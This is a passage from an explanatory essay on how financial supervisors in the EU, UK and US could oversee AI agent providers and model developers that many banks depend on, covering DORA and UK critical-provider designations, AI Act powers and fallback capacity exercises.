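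These shares don't separate drafted letters from released payments, so the leading provider of office assistants could have a small share of payment work. They also don't measure how long firms could manage without a supplier. One bank's concentration index has the same limits.

A firm may also name the company that sold it an agent without knowing whose model the agent uses. None of these figures is specific to agents that run on a provider's infrastructure.

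European supervisors have a better source in banks' DORA registers, which follow a common template, although a register may omit the developers behind non-critical services. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the ECB called in November 2026 for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. The ECB research found that firms could face shared risks even when they used the same technology for different tasks. It also found that surveys of AI use aren't directly comparable, because their definitions, populations and questions differ.

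The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, described similar gaps in October 2025. Most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI, and they lacked agreed definitions and comparable data. In 2026 the board consulted on 12 principles for adopting AI responsibly, according to Funcas (2026), a Spanish research foundation. The principles concern how firms govern AI, so they won't by themselves show which firms depend on which providers.

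A more useful table would have one row for each critical function at each bank, and columns for the agent provider, the model developer, the cloud company, the planned fallback and the time needed to switch. A supervisor could sort it by developer to count how many functions would stop if one developer failed, and by fallback to see whether 60 banks were counting on the same second provider.

Supervisors have begun asking banks directly about AI. US examiners were raising it in routine examinations in June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, Reuters reported that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced models (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026). The questions covered Chinese-developed technology,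 AI agents in cyber defence and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

The report relied on six unnamed people, so it can't establish how many banks received the questions or how they answered. The questions are sensible, but each bank can answer only for itself, so supervisors will learn about shared dependence on one provider only if someone compares the answers.

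### Who can inspect the providers

Supervisors have traditionally reached technology companies through the banks that use them. Some can now also oversee the companies directly.

In the EU, the three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology provider as critical. They made their first designations on 18 November 2025, using data from banks' registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. There were 19 companies:

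| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Technology services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT Data, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

The list includes Google, Microsoft and IBM, which develop AI models, but no company that specialises in them, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. There is no timetable for adding them.

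A model developer could be designated as critical under DORA without selling anything to a bank, because reliance through subcontractors counts. The four criteria are the effect that a large failure at the provider would have on financial services, the importance of the firms that rely on it, their reliance on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. If 60 banks each used a different agent provider and all 60 providers used one developer's model, that developer could meet the criteria. A provider that the authorities haven't designated can ask for designation, as PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes.

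The UK's regime is similar, but the Treasury designates the companies, usually on the regulators' recommendation. It may designate a company only if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). All four are also on the EU's list. The Treasury's list includes no specialist AI developer, although in April the Bank of England had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026)).

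The US has no such list. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine a company that performs certain services for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself. These services include bookkeeping, accounting and similar functions, and repairing payments would probably count. The agencies already examine large data-processing companies together and share reports with the banks that use those companies. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model developer whose only contract is with the agent provider.

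| Regime | What the authority can demand | What it can do if the company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|
| EU, DORA | Information, investigations, inspections, and a response to recommendations | Daily penalties for refusing to cooperate; as a last resort, national supervisors can make banks stop using the service |
| UK, critical third parties | Information, resilience tests, incident reports and compliance with the regulators' rules | Public censure, and restrictions on the company's services to financial firms |
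| US, Bank Service Company Act | Examination of the services it performs for banks | Enforcement action in some cases, or pressure through the banks |
| EU, AI Act | Documents, and access to a model in order to evaluate it | Fines, and restriction or withdrawal of the model |

Under DORA, a provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses to comply, for up to six months. The maximum is €1 million a day for a provider with yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, but about €490 a day for an agent provider with yearly turnover of €18 million, which might choose to pay rather than comply. A provider can reject the overseer's recommendations if it gives its reasons, though the overseer may publicise the refusal.

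### How the AI Act's powers differ

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and require its developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers over model developers are stronger than any financial supervisor's, but they serve a different purpose.

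The Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but its meaning could mislead a bank supervisor. It refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The strictest duties could therefore apply to a powerful new model that no bank uses, but not to an older, less capable one that 60 banks rely on to release payments.

The Commission could ask how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, but it is unlikely to ask how quickly the developer could restore service to banks, or whether an agent provider releases updates in stages. Most agent providers aren't subject to these rules, because they use another company's model without substantially altering it.

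### Whether to designate AI companies

The best argument for designation is that no single bank can solve some of the problems. A bank can test its own agent every night, but it can't make a model developer release updates to a few clients first or warn every client when one finds a fault. A single overseer could also save 60 banks from each asking the same question, and it could examine a developer that refuses to give banks audit rights.

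However, several authorities may ask a company for the same things. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already answer to overseers in both the EU and the UK, and an AI developer would also answer to the Commission under the AI Act. This overlap seems manageable, since the EU and UK authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026, according to Business Quarter, and they could accept the same test results and incident reports.

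A harder problem to avoid is that a bank's managers may assume a designated provider is safe and check it less carefully. The FCA says that designation is different from authorisation, that oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, and that the firms remain responsible for their own arrangements. An agent could always be available and still pay the wrong suppliers. Bank supervisors can reduce this problem by refusing to accept a provider's designation as evidence that a bank has tested its agent.

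Designation could also help the largest companies stay large. If compliance cost €5 million a year, a developer with revenue of €10 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while an agent provider with revenue of €18 million would spend 28%. Small companies would normally escape this cost because authorities designate only providers that many firms depend on. The greater danger is that banks will come to prefer designated companies and stop considering others. That may be one reason AI companies are interested in being designated, though they may just prefer one overseer to visits from hundreds of banks. In November 2026 the trade association techUK asked for the opposite result in a paper on how more competition and choice among AI and cloud suppliers could help financial firms (Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026)).

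The most serious objection is that the authorities may have little power where the important decisions are made. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over US cloud companies, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, a bank may keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if the provider sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But the subsidiary might employ lawyers and salespeople in Dublin while engineers in California decide when to update the model. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the provider consents and the foreign authorities do not object.

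As a last resort, supervisors could order banks to stop using an agent, but ordering 60 banks to stop would cause the joint outage they wanted to prevent. The threat of such an order is credible only if the banks have fallbacks that can all work at the same time.

Even so, designating a model developer seems worthwhile once many banks depend on it for critical functions, because an overseer with imperfect powers could still obtain information that no bank can get. Agents alone may not yet have created that much dependence on any specialist developer, since few UK firms in the 2026 survey used agents for sensitive work such as initiating payments. A small agent provider is probably easier to supervise through the banks that use it, which can reduce the agent's authority the same day.

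Supervisors can start assessing the shared risk without designating any provider. A supervisor could ask 100 banks what they would do if their main agent stopped at 09:00 on a given Tuesday, then add up the demands on each fallback. If 60 banks each planned to send 2,000 cases to the same provider, and it could take only 10,000, the exercise would reveal a shortfall of 110,000 cases without affecting live payments.
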